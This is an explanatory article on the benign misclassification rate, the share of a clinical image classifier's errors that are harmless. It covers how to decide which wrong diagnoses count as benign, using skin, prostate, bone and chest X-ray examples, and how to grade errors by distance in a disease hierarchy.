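# Benign misclassification rate: measuring how harmful a clinical image classifier's errors are

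## What the benign misclassification rate measures

The benign misclassification rate is the share of a medical image classifier's errors that are harmless. The classifier is a program that takes a picture of a patient's skin, tissue or organs and names a disease. An error is harmless if it makes no important difference to care. For example, if the program mistakes one harmless growth for another, the doctor's advice stays the same. Other errors, such as mistaking a cancer for a mole, can be fatal. The rate complements accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, because accuracy does not distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

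### From scores to a table of errors

A multi-class classifier chooses among three or more diagnoses. It gives every class a score for each image and predicts the class with the highest score. *Continual Learning for Histopathology Image Classification in Class-Incremental Learning*, a study of programs that classify small patches of bowel tissue, includes the scores for one patch of tumour: 38.67% for normal tissue, 31.65% for mucus and 25.28% for tumour. The program therefore predicted "normal" and missed the tumour. The measures in this section use only the final prediction, so they count a near-tie like this one the same as a mistake made with 99% confidence.

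A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often the classifier predicted each class. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of error. The table below gives invented results for two classifiers, A and B, on the same 1,000 skin images. Moles and benign keratoses (warty, harmless growths) are benign lesions, meaning they are not cancerous. Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer.

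| True class | A predicts mole | A predicts keratosis | A predicts melanoma | B predicts mole | B predicts keratosis | B predicts melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (600) | 550 | 45 | 5 | 568 | 12 | 20 |
| Keratosis (200) | 35 | 160 | 5 | 8 | 182 | 10 |
| Melanoma (200) | 7 | 3 | 190 | 35 | 15 | 150 |

Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images. The diagonal sums to 550 + 160 + 190 = 900 for A and 568 + 182 + 150 = 900 for B. Each classifier is therefore 90% accurate on the 1,000 images and makes 100 errors.

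The errors are very different. A confuses moles with keratoses 80 times, which is harmless. Its other 20 errors are 10 missed melanomas and 10 false alarms, in which it predicts melanoma for a benign lesion. B makes 20 harmless errors, misses 50 melanomas and raises 30 false alarms. Most patients would readily choose to be examined with A, which has a benign misclassification rate of 80%, compared with 20% for B.

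Cabitza and Campagner (2019), in *Who wants accurate models?*, observe that accuracy is much more common in the medical literature than any other measure of a model's performance. They object that it leaves out the impact of errors and the preferences of the clinicians who would use the model. In the bowel tissue study, the model DualPrompt had lower overall accuracy than DER++ but confused normal tissue with tumour 3 times, compared with 13 times for DER++. A ranking by accuracy can therefore reverse when only the most serious confusions count, although these counts are small and cover only one pair of classes, so they don't settle which model is safer.

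Sensitivity and specificity come from the same table but require merging its classes into two diagnostic groups, here benign and malignant. Sensitivity is the share of malignant cases that the classifier places in the malignant group, which is 190/200 (95%) for A and 150/200 (75%) for B. Specificity is the share of benign cases that it places in the benign group, which is 790/800 (98.75%) for A and 770/800 (96.25%) for B. A mole predicted as a keratosis counts as correct because both classes are in the benign group.

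Sensitivity and specificity need to be read together, because a program that answers "malignant" almost every time will have very high sensitivity. In *Can Multimodal Decision Models Classify Breast Ultrasound Images?* (2026), a model named CLEF recognised 592 of 607 malignant images in one dataset, a sensitivity of 97.53%, but only 164 of 1,268 benign images, a specificity of 12.93%. Its overall accuracy works out at about 40%.

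Anyone reading a published table should check two conventions before calculating anything. One is its orientation. The invented table above has true classes in rows, while *Quaternion Nondecimated Wavelet Descriptors for Multiclass Breast Histology Classification* (2026) puts them in columns. Reading a table the wrong way round turns missed cancers into false alarms. For classifier B it would give a sensitivity of 150/180, or 83%, in place of 75%. (The count of harmless errors would survive the mistake, because a mole predicted as a keratosis and a keratosis predicted as a mole are equally harmless.)

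Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Most medical papers use "positive" for the disease. *Multiple EffNet/ResNet Architectures for Melanoma Classification* (2022) uses it for benign lesions, so a benign lesion classified as benign is a true positive. Under that convention, a false alarm is a "false negative" and a missed melanoma is a "false positive".

### Two meanings of "benign"

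A benign misclassification is a wrong prediction that makes no important difference to the patient's care. "Benign" here describes the consequences of the error, whereas in "benign lesion" it means that the growth is not cancer. Often only one of the two meanings applies to a given case.

If a classifier predicts "benign mole" for a melanoma, the error is a non-benign misclassification, even though the prediction contains the word "benign". It is among the worst possible errors because the cancer may go on growing untreated. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) use this case in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* to introduce their method for training safer classifiers. They call confusing two benign skin lesions "a manageable disagreement", but describe confusing a melanoma with a benign mole as a potential fatality.

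Misclassifying a benign lesion can also do harm, depending on which class the classifier predicts. If it predicts melanoma for a harmless mole, the patient may go through a biopsy and weeks of fear. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates consider this safer than the reverse error, since further tests follow, but they describe the psychological harm and financial cost as severe. *LungCNET*, a comparison of six models for lung images, found that misclassified benign cases were more often labelled "normal" than malignant, and it treats the former error as less consequential.

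The breast tissue results in the quaternion wavelet study show how misleading it would be to read "benign misclassification" as "misclassified as benign". The study's classifier sorted images into normal tissue, benign lesions, in situ carcinoma (cancer that has not yet spread into the surrounding tissue) and invasive carcinoma. Over repeated tests, it wrongly predicted "benign" for 1,632 normal images, 1,286 in situ images and 1,656 invasive ones. If "benign misclassification" meant "misclassified as benign", all 4,574 of these errors would count, although about 64% of them were on images of carcinoma.

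*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), also by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, uses "benign" both as the name of a group of skin lesions and as an adjective for tolerable errors. Context usually makes the sense clear in prose, but a column heading in a results table lacks that context.

### A name without a settled formula

No published paper appears to define a measure under the exact name "benign misclassification rate", so the term has no settled formula, though researchers report closely related measures under other names. A reader could reasonably interpret the term in at least four ways, each of which gives a different result for the invented classifiers.

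| Possible reading | Classifier A | Classifier B | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors as a share of all errors | 80/100 = 80% | 20/100 = 20% | Higher, at equal accuracy |
| Harmless errors as a share of all images | 80/1,000 = 8% | 20/1,000 = 2% | Higher, at equal accuracy |
| Malignant cases predicted as benign, as a share of malignant cases | 10/200 = 5% | 50/200 = 25% | Lower |
| Benign cases predicted as malignant, as a share of benign cases | 10/800 = 1.25% | 30/800 = 3.75% | Lower |

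For classifier B, 20% of the errors are harmless and 25% of the melanomas go unrecognised. The two numbers are similar, so a reader could confuse them and badly misjudge the classifier.

The last three readings in the table resemble measures in the literature. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) divides by all cases. It tested a system that answers questions from the records of blood cancer patients, not an image classifier, but the errors were sorted in a similar way. A reviewer separated "clinically insignificant" errors from "clinically significant" ones by asking whether a clinician who relied on the wrong answer would be expected to manage the patient differently. The paper reports the rate of clinically significant errors, which was 33 in 469 cases, or 7.0%.

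The share of malignant cases predicted as benign is the miss rate, equal to one minus sensitivity. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* uses the name "critical error rate" and this formula:

critical error rate = (malignant cases predicted as benign ÷ all malignant cases) × 100

On ISIC 2018, a public collection of magnified skin images, a classifier with standard training had a critical error rate of 39.09%. Giving rare classes more weight in training lowered it to 25.73%.

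The measure with the most similar name is the share of benign cases that a classifier gets wrong. *Identifying factors that may influence the classification performance of radiomics models*, a study of breast X-rays taken with a contrast dye, calls this the "misclassification rate for benign lesions" and finds that larger lesions and certain image artifacts may raise it. The benign misclassification rate instead measures how harmful a classifier's errors are.

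Which error the rate counts can change which system looks better. *DALPHIN* (2026), a comparison of AI assistants for pathology, reports rates for OpenAI's GPT of 10.7% for benign lesions classified as malignant and 33.5% for malignant lesions classified as benign. For Google's Gemini, the rates were 19.6% and 8.9%. GPT therefore looks better if the measure counts false alarms, but Gemini looks much better if it counts missed cancers.

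From here on, "benign misclassification rate" means harmless errors divided by all errors, unless a sentence gives another denominator. This version measures the kind of mistakes separately from their number, so it can distinguish A from B when accuracy can't. Readers always need the accuracy as well, to know how many mistakes there are.

The definition also requires a classifier with more than two classes. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* tested a program that separates tumours on the surface of the eye from benign lesions. The program classified 12 of 50 benign lesions as tumours (24.0%) and 7 of 40 tumours as benign (17.5%). With only two possible answers, each of those 19 errors is either a false alarm or a missed tumour, so the benign misclassification rate is zero, as it would be for any program doing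 this task. The rate is informative only when at least two of the classes are so alike that a doctor would not worry about a mix-up between them. Deciding which classes meet that condition is a medical judgement, and the rate depends on it.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that some errors are worse than others is much older than medical image classifiers. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory using a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of predicting each class when another class is true. The cost can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The best prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the most probable class. For the bowel tissue patch described earlier, a 25% chance of tumour could justify acting as though tumour were present. In Elkan's terms, the benign misclassification rate uses a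 very crude cost matrix with only two values for errors, zero if the error is harmless and one otherwise. The average cost per error is then one minus the rate.

Research on everyday photographs took up the question separately. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an autonomous car does less harm by mistaking a lamppost for a tree than by mistaking a person for a tree, though standard measures score the two errors the same. They graded mistakes using WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts that underlies ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A mistake counted as more severe the further up the hierarchy one had to go to find a category containing both the true and the predicted class. Well-known classifiers had made far fewer mistakes over the years, but the mix of mild and severe ones had barely changed.

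Bertinetto and colleagues also explain why the field had neglected such measures. The organisers of the ImageNet competition tried a hierarchical measure alongside two ordinary error rates, found that all three ranked the entries in the same order, and kept the simplest. That was sensible for a contest, but in medicine a buyer may face two classifiers with equal accuracy and needs to know what happens to the patients each one gets wrong.

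Another line of work began with the difference between human and machine mistakes. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates credit Baeza-Yates and Estévez-Almenzar with formalising "non-human errors", which defy common sense, such as confidently mistaking a dog for a cat. That work appeared at a 2022 workshop. Its organisers, Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and colleagues (2022), wrote in *Preface for the IJCAI-22 Workshop on AI Evaluation Beyond Metrics (EBeM)* that they wanted to challenge the habit of judging AI systems by aggregate scores.

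*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* applies the distinction to pet photographs and then to medical images. Its classifier for cat and dog breeds made 4,280 errors on 18,500 photographs. Of these errors, 1,843 confused a cat with a dog, and the other 2,437 confused breeds of the same species. If the same-species errors count as harmless, the equivalent of the benign misclassification rate is 57%. For skin lesions and prostate tissue, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates define a non-human error as one that mistakes a benign case for a malignant one, or the reverse.

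The name fits that second use poorly, because people make such errors too. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates concede this for skin lesions but say that their real target is harmful errors. Some evidence from face recognition suggests that machines and people struggle with the same cases. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo asked volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The volunteers agreed with one another moderately well on pairs that the machines had judged correctly (a score of 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but no better than chance on pairs that the machines had got wrong (−0.05). A mistake that a competent doctor might also make can still leave a melanoma untreated, so resemblance to human error is a poor test of whether a misclassification is benign.

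## Deciding which wrong diagnoses count as benign

Counting harmless errors requires first deciding which errors are harmless and recording that decision in a severity matrix. This table has the same rows and columns as the confusion matrix, and each cell contains a rating of how serious it is to predict the column's class when the row's class is true. The benign misclassification rate can change greatly with this decision. For example, one classifier of prostate tissue has a rate of 71% if confusing one grade of cancer with another counts as harmless, and 0% if it doesn't.

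### Filling in the matrix

A classifier with K classes can make K × (K − 1) kinds of error, each an ordered pair of true class and predicted class. The person filling in the matrix decides whether each kind is benign, which means 12 decisions for four classes and 42 for seven. An error is benign if a patient with the true disease would receive essentially the right care at the right time when the doctor acted on the predicted one.

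Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates use three values in the severity matrix of *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. For two benign classes and two malignant ones, it looks like this:

| True class | Predicts benign 1 | Predicts benign 2 | Predicts malignant 1 | Predicts malignant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign 1 | 1 | 1 | α | α |
| Benign 2 | 1 | 1 | α | α |
| Malignant 1 | β | β | 1 | 1 |
| Malignant 2 | β | β | 1 | 1 |

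Here α is the penalty for a false alarm and β is the penalty for a missed malignancy. Their preferred values are α = 5 and β = 20. The matrix entries multiply the ordinary training penalty, so even the diagonal contains a 1. To use the matrix for the benign misclassification rate, we ignore the diagonal, count every other 1 as benign and count α and β as non-benign.

The rate needs only a yes or no for each cell of the matrix, but it's worth marking false alarms and missed malignancies separately, because a single "harmful" mark can hide a rise in one behind a fall in the other. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tested a step that changes suspicious predictions after the classifier has made them. On skin images, it cut the errors that crossed the line between benign and malignant from 220 to 145, which they describe as a 34.1% reduction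 in dangerous errors. In their breakdown, false alarms fell from 153 to 75, while missed malignancies rose from 67 to 70.

### Sorting by diagnostic group

The simplest rule counts an error as benign if the true and predicted classes belong to the same diagnostic group. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates apply it to four public datasets in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*. The last column below shows how many of the possible kinds of error the rule counts as benign.

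| Dataset | Benign or non-critical group | Malignant or critical group | Harmless kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2018 (skin) | Mole, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma, vascular lesion | Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis | 18 of 42 |
| Brain tumour MRI | No tumour | Glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour | 6 of 12 |
| BreaKHis (breast tissue) | Adenosis, fibroadenoma, phyllodes tumour, tubular adenoma | Ductal, lobular, mucinous and papillary carcinoma | 24 of 56 |
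| SICAPv2 (prostate tissue) | Non-cancerous tissue | Gleason grades 3, 4 and 5 | 6 of 12 |

Once the groups exist, a computer can sort every error, and two research teams with the same groups will get the same count. The choice of groups is still subjective, so it is not quite accurate to say, as Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates do in *Improving Model Safety*, that this kind of definition "removes subjective ambiguity".

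The difficulty is clearest in the brain and prostate datasets, where the non-critical group has only one class. A classifier can't confuse two harmless conditions there, so every error counted as harmless confuses two kinds of tumour or two grades of cancer. The prostate classifier in *Improving Model Safety* made 670 errors, and the 479 that confused one cancer grade with another account for its entire benign misclassification rate of 71%.

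Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates accept part of this criticism. They write in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* that a rigid two-group matrix may oversimplify risk in complex diseases that experts often disagree about, and they suggest that future matrices could use probabilities.

### Sorting by treatment and urgency

A stricter rule counts an error as benign only if the correct and predicted diagnoses lead to the same treatment with the same urgency. It takes longer to apply because someone has to look up the care for every class, but it follows directly from the definition of a benign misclassification.

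Prostate cancer is a good test case. Pathologists grade the tissue by how abnormal it looks, with grade 5 the most aggressive, and add two grades to get the patient's Gleason score. The European guidelines, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki et al., 2026), recommend active surveillance for patients with low-risk disease who are expected to live more than ten years. Surveillance means regular blood tests, examinations and repeat biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer progresses. Disease counts as low-risk if the Gleason score is 6 or less, such as 3 + 3, and the results of other tests are reassuring.

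A score of 9 or 10, which requires some grade 5 tissue, puts the patient in the high-risk group. The main options are surgery for selected patients, or radiotherapy with two to three years of hormone therapy. Confusing grade 3 with grade 5 could therefore lead a doctor to watch an aggressive cancer, or to give years of treatment to someone who needed none. Confusing neighbouring grades can also matter, because selected patients with a score of 3 + 4 may choose surveillance, but the guidelines exclude patients with 4 + 3, where the more aggressive grade predominates.

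The guidelines even give reason to doubt the order of severity. According to them, diagnosis should find significant cancers and leave insignificant ones undetected, and low-risk prostate cancer is insignificant in almost all men. The group rule treats predicting "non-cancerous" for grade 3 tissue as a fatal error and predicting grade 3 for grade 5 tissue as safe, but by the guidelines' standard the first error may often do less harm than the second.

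Two things complicate the comparison. First, SICAPv2 consists of small patches of tissue, whereas doctors choose treatment from the whole biopsy and other tests, so one misgraded patch may not affect treatment. Second, the harm depends on the patient. Cornford and colleagues recommend watchful waiting for people without symptoms who are expected to live less than ten years, whether their localised disease is low-risk or high-risk. The same confusion of grades could therefore be harmless for a frail man of 88 but seriously harmful for a healthy man of 60, and a matrix of classes cannot record this difference.

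The brain tumour grouping has a similar problem. Gliomas grow from the brain's supporting cells, and the most common malignant form in adults is very aggressive. Most meningiomas are benign growths in the membranes around the brain, and doctors can often just monitor a small one. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates grouped these scans by whether a tumour was present, not by how doctors would treat it. One of their models had a critical error rate of 0% on this dataset, and the rate would still have been 0% if the model had mistaken every glioma for a meningioma. Anyone who uses the grouping should first check its pairs of tumour types against a brain tumour guideline.

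*A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023) lists the best management for each of the seven ISIC skin lesion classes. Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma call for excision, actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch of sun-damaged skin) for local therapy, and the four benign classes for dismissal. The benign group passes the treatment test because all four classes lead to the same decision, but the malignant group fails because actinic keratosis needs different treatment from the other two.

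Melanoma and basal cell carcinoma also differ in urgency. The cancer charity Macmillan's *Skin cancer referral guidelines* sort British referrals into routine, within two weeks and within 48 hours. GPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, recommends an appointment within two weeks if magnified images suggest melanoma, but a routine referral for a suspected basal cell carcinoma. *Quality statement 2* from NICE, which sets standards for care in England, lists melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and rare skin cancers as reasons for urgent assessment. A program that mistakes a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma has still found a cancer, but the patient may wait longer for an appointment.

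An apparently serious error can also be harmless if both diagnoses lead to the same treatment. Pathologists can use the MPATH-Dx scheme to group pigmented skin lesions by risk instead of by traditional diagnosis. According to *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma*, the 2023 version puts melanoma in situ, which has not grown into deeper skin, in the same class as a mole with highly abnormal cells. Patients with either lesion would need surgery to remove a wider margin of skin, so confusing the two need not change their care, even though one is malignant and the other benign. The guidelines also say that few doctors use the scheme.

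A matrix for ISIC 2018 can't express this exception, because the dataset has one class for all melanomas and one for all moles. The cell for a melanoma predicted as a mole covers both early and invasive lesions. It has to count as non-benign because the error would endanger some of the patients.

More generally, the name of a disease doesn't determine its treatment. *Predicting the clinical management of skin lesions using deep learning* found that having a program predict management directly was more accurate than inferring management from its predicted diagnosis. Developers who care mainly about treatment may do better to have the program predict treatment and count the errors in those predictions.

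### Disagreement over missed cancers

Researchers who consider what happens to the patient can still reach opposite conclusions about the same cell of a confusion matrix. In *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, Ocak and Çatak (2026) trained a program to sort 3,746 X-rays into normal bone, benign lesions and malignant lesions. It classified 37 of the 342 malignant cases as benign and one as normal.

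Ocak and Çatak are alarmed only by the last error, which they say could have catastrophic consequences. They call the 37, along with 80 benign lesions predicted as malignant, a "conservative failure mode", because in practice either label would lead to a biopsy or further scans. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates take the opposite view of skin lesions and breast tissue, calling any malignant case predicted as benign a fatal error. Their example is a breast carcinoma that a program labelled as a benign adenoma.

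The disagreement is partly about what a hospital does after a "benign" prediction. If every patient with a visible bone lesion gets a biopsy or a specialist's review, doctors will probably catch the 37 cancers. But if a doctor skips the biopsy because of a benign label, those cancers are missed. That risk is serious enough that the cell should count as non-benign unless the hospital guarantees the follow-up. Ocak and Çatak seem uneasy about it too. Later in the same discussion, they include malignant lesions predicted as benign in the "residual safety risk" and propose that a person review any prediction made with less than 80% confidence.

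The choice greatly affects the rate. At 96.05% accuracy, the program made about 148 errors. Of these, 117 confused benign with malignant lesions, three confused normal bone with malignant lesions, and the remaining 28 or so confused normal bone with benign lesions. If only the 28 are harmless, the benign misclassification rate is 19%. If the 117 "conservative" errors also count as harmless, it is 98%.

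The reassuring figure of one in 342 also needs some caution, because with so few errors the 95% confidence interval extends to 1.62%. The task was also easier because the images were cropped around lesions that experts had already marked. When Ocak and Çatak gave the program whole X-rays, it predicted "normal" for 21 of the 342 malignant cases, or 6.1%. Their counts are not entirely consistent. They report four such errors over three complete runs, but their analysis of the worst failures lists six from only part of those runs.

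### Sorting by resemblance to human error

Another possible rule is to count an error as benign if a competent person might have made it. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call errors within a diagnostic group "human-like", but they didn't ask anyone to diagnose the images, so they are really applying the group rule. They acknowledge that sorting errors by outcome doesn't fully capture how people and models differ in reaching decisions.

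A proper test needs human diagnoses of images that classifiers get wrong. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected such diagnoses for skin lesions in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five types of image classifier on ISIC 2019, a public collection with eight classes, and tested each type on every image using a model that had not been trained on that image. All five types got the same 823 images wrong. To check whether this was a coincidence, they shuffled each model's errors among the images 100,000 times. Chance alone produced between zero and about three shared errors.

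Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 270 images without knowing the right answers. The set contained 190 hard images that the models had got wrong and 80 control images that every model had got right. Cino and colleagues compared the majority diagnosis with the true one, leaving out cases where the doctors were too uncertain or divided. The kappa scores below measure agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

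| Result | Hard images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis correct | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the true diagnosis (kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the doctors (kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Melanomas recognised | 53% | 90% |

The doctors struggled with the same images as the programs, but the study doesn't establish that they gave the same wrong answers. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or low quality. The study also involved only six doctors, who couldn't examine the patients in person.

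The results still count heavily against the human-error rule. Of the 58 hard melanomas with a majority diagnosis, the doctors diagnosed 18 as moles and three as other benign lesions. Under the rule, the same 21 errors would count as benign if a program made them.

The study also undermines the idea that people's mistakes stay within a diagnostic group. The specialists' majority diagnosis was wrong for 107 hard images. Under the ISIC 2018 groups, with squamous cell carcinoma added to the malignant group, 26 of these errors were missed malignancies, 33 were false alarms, and 48 stayed within a group. More than half were therefore of the kind that *Improving Model Safety* calls "non-human".

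The rule could also excuse different errors depending on which people the researchers ask. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, who studied face recognition, point out that the phrase "human error" implies a uniformity that hardly exists, because perception varies from person to person. The dermatologists likewise had low agreement on the hard images.

### A procedure for reaching a decision

Whether a cell counts as benign should depend on treatment and urgency, with the diagnostic groups as a first draft. The people deciding should first write down the setting, including who will see the program's prediction and what will happen after each label. The setting matters because, as the bone study shows, the same cell can be harmless in a hospital that biopsies every lesion and dangerous in one that doesn't.

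They should also finish the matrix before they see any results. Someone who already has the confusion matrix knows which cells contain the most errors, and can greatly raise the rate by calling one or two of them harmless. In a good example from Barata and colleagues, three dermatologists agreed in advance on a table of rewards and penalties for every combination of true and predicted skin disease, which the researchers then used to train their program.

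Several clinicians should fill in the matrix separately before comparing answers. For a later part of the study, Barata and colleagues asked 12 dermatologists for their own tables, received ten complete sets and used the median values. For a matrix of yes-or-no answers, a majority vote can replace the median. *Implementing the Melanocytic Pathology Assessment Tool and Hierarchy for Diagnosis* describes a more thorough method for agreeing on diagnoses, which would also suit a severity matrix. Three skin pathologists reviewed each case independently, then reached a consensus through a modified Delphi process, a structured way for experts to revise their opinions after seeing those of the group.

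Patients should also have a say, particularly about false alarms, because they undergo the resulting biopsies. Barata and colleagues list the absence of patients' preferences as a limitation of their work.

The clinicians' agreement should be measured before they discuss their answers. Suppose that one clinician fills in the ISIC 2018 matrix by diagnostic group and marks 18 of the 42 kinds of error as harmless. Another goes by treatment and urgency and marks only the 12 within the benign group. They agree on 36 cells, or 86%. Two people who marked 18 and 12 cells at random would agree on about 53%, so kappa is

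(0.86 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.70.

That is fairly good agreement overall, but the two clinicians disagree about every confusion between malignant classes. The disputed pairs therefore need a separate list, with the reasons on each side.

Publishing the full matrix lets other people check it. The supplement to *MOMO* (Jonske, Dederichs and colleagues, 2021) lists every combination that counted as a minor error for a program that sorts medical scans by type, such as a scan of the spine, and doesn't diagnose disease. An error was minor if the label was correct but slightly too general, because it wouldn't cause an unnecessary examination or make a scan impossible to find. The errors were graded automatically.

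Finally, whoever reports the rate should calculate it a second time with every disputed pair counted as non-benign. The dispute doesn't matter much if both results lead to the same conclusion, but readers need to see both if they don't.

### A worked example with seven skin classes

Suppose a clinic will use a program's diagnosis to decide how soon a patient sees a specialist and what treatment to plan. The clinicians fill in the matrix for the seven ISIC 2018 classes, using the treatments that Barata and colleagues list and the British referral times.

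| True class | Predicts mole | Predicts benign keratosis | Predicts dermatofibroma | Predicts vascular lesion | Predicts actinic keratosis | Predicts basal cell carcinoma | Predicts melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | – | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Benign keratosis | Harmless | – | Harmless | Harmless | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Dermatofibroma | Harmless | Harmless | – | Harmless | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
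| Vascular lesion | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | – | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Actinic keratosis | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | – | Excess | Excess |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Too little | – | Excess |
| Melanoma | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Too little | Too little | – |

The 12 cells counted as harmless all lead to dismissal. They might not be harmless in a clinic for people with many moles and a high risk of melanoma, where doctors monitor moles for changes. If the classifier predicted that a mole was a dermatofibroma, doctors could stop monitoring it.

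The 12 false alarms and 12 missed malignancies are non-benign. That leaves the six confusions within the malignant group, all of which the group rule would count as benign. Three of them lead to too little care or delayed care, and the clinicians agree that these are non-benign. For example, a melanoma predicted as actinic keratosis might get local therapy when it needs excision.

In the other three pairs, the patient gets more care than they need, or gets it sooner. One clinician thinks an early appointment for a basal cell carcinoma does no harm. Another objects that the patient will spend two weeks believing they have melanoma, and that someone with actinic keratosis might have an unnecessary operation. The panel records all three pairs as disputed.

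In *Improving Model Safety*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report 314 errors by a skin classifier: 64 within the benign group, 30 within the malignant group, 153 false alarms and 67 missed malignancies. The group rule gives a benign misclassification rate of 94/314, or 30%. Counting every confusion within the malignant group as non-benign gives 64/314, or 20%. If the panel accepted the three disputed pairs as harmless, the rate would be between these two, but we can't calculate it exactly because the published counts don't divide the 30 errors within the malignant group by class.

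The stricter calculation can also test a claim of improvement. After the correction step, the skin classifier made 250 errors, with 78 in the benign group and 27 in the malignant group. Its rate rose from 30% to 42% by the group rule and from 20% to 31% by the stricter one, so it rose however the panel settles its dispute. The prostate classifier's rate rose from 71% to 74% by the group rule. If confusions between cancer grades count as non-benign, its rate was 0% before and after the correction.

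## Grading errors by distance in a disease hierarchy

A classifier with seven classes can make only 42 kinds of error, so clinicians can rate each one by hand. This takes much longer with more classes. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a chest X-ray collection with 14 labels, which allow 182 possible confusions. A quicker method is to arrange the diseases in a tree, with related diseases on the same branch, and have a computer score each error by the distance between the true and predicted classes. These scores can take several values, whereas a yes-or-no severity matrix has only two. The drawback is that confusing related diseases can still be harmful.

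### Scoring errors with a small tree

Suppose that a program gives each chest X-ray one of six results, which we arrange like this:

- All results (height 2)
  - Fluid (height 1): pleural effusion, consolidation, oedema
  - Bone (height 1): rib fracture, osteopenia
  - No finding (height 0)

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, consolidation is fluid or pus filling the lung's air spaces, and oedema is fluid that has leaked into the lung, often because of heart failure. Osteopenia is low bone density. The fluid group comes from *Clinically-Inspired Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-rays* (Asadi, Sodoké and colleagues, 2025), which also puts pneumonia in that group. The bone group comes from *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (Schaper, Di Folco and colleagues, 2026).

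In their work on photographs, Bertinetto and colleagues measured the severity of a mistake by the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes. This ancestor is the smallest group that contains both classes, and its height is the number of steps down to its furthest leaf (a class with nothing below it). If the program predicts effusion for a consolidation, the smallest group containing both is "fluid", so the severity is 1. If it predicts a rib fracture instead, the smallest group is "all results", so the severity is 2. The full set of scores is below.

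| True class | Predicts effusion | Predicts consolidation | Predicts oedema | Predicts fracture | Predicts osteopenia | Predicts no finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Consolidation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Oedema | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rib fracture | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Osteopenia | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| No finding | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

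Larger trees often come from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's system of disease codes. As Srivastava and Mishra (2023) point out in *Severity of error in hierarchical datasets*, the codes already form a hierarchy. For example, codes beginning with J cover respiratory diseases, with groups of related diseases below them. *H-DDx* (2025) uses the ICD-10 hierarchy to grade diagnoses that language models write in words. It converts each diagnosis to an ICD-10 code and gives partial credit if the predicted and true codes share ancestors.

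To get a benign misclassification rate from a tree, we choose a cutoff and count every error with a severity at or below it as benign. Suppose the program makes 10 errors on 100 X-rays, six with a severity of 1 and four with a severity of 2. With a cutoff of 1, the rate is 60%. The average severity is (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) ÷ 10 = 1.4. In a tree of this height, the average is always 2 minus the rate, so distance scores add information only if the tree has more levels.

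### Why the average can mislead

The average severity can fall when a program gets worse. If the program above makes the same 10 errors and 10 more with a severity of 1, it is wrong twice as often and still makes the four serious errors, but both measures appear to improve. Its average severity falls from 1.4 to 24/20 = 1.2, and its benign misclassification rate rises from 60% to 80%.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues found this in practice in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021). They trained classifiers on two large photograph collections, using other researchers' methods for making mistakes milder. In the settings that seemed to show a good trade-off, the classifiers had mostly added mild mistakes, while the number of severe ones stayed about the same. *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (2023) gives an extreme case. A classifier whose only mistake is to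 call a maple a rocket has a worse average per mistake than one that gets every image wrong but always picks a similar class, such as oak for maple.

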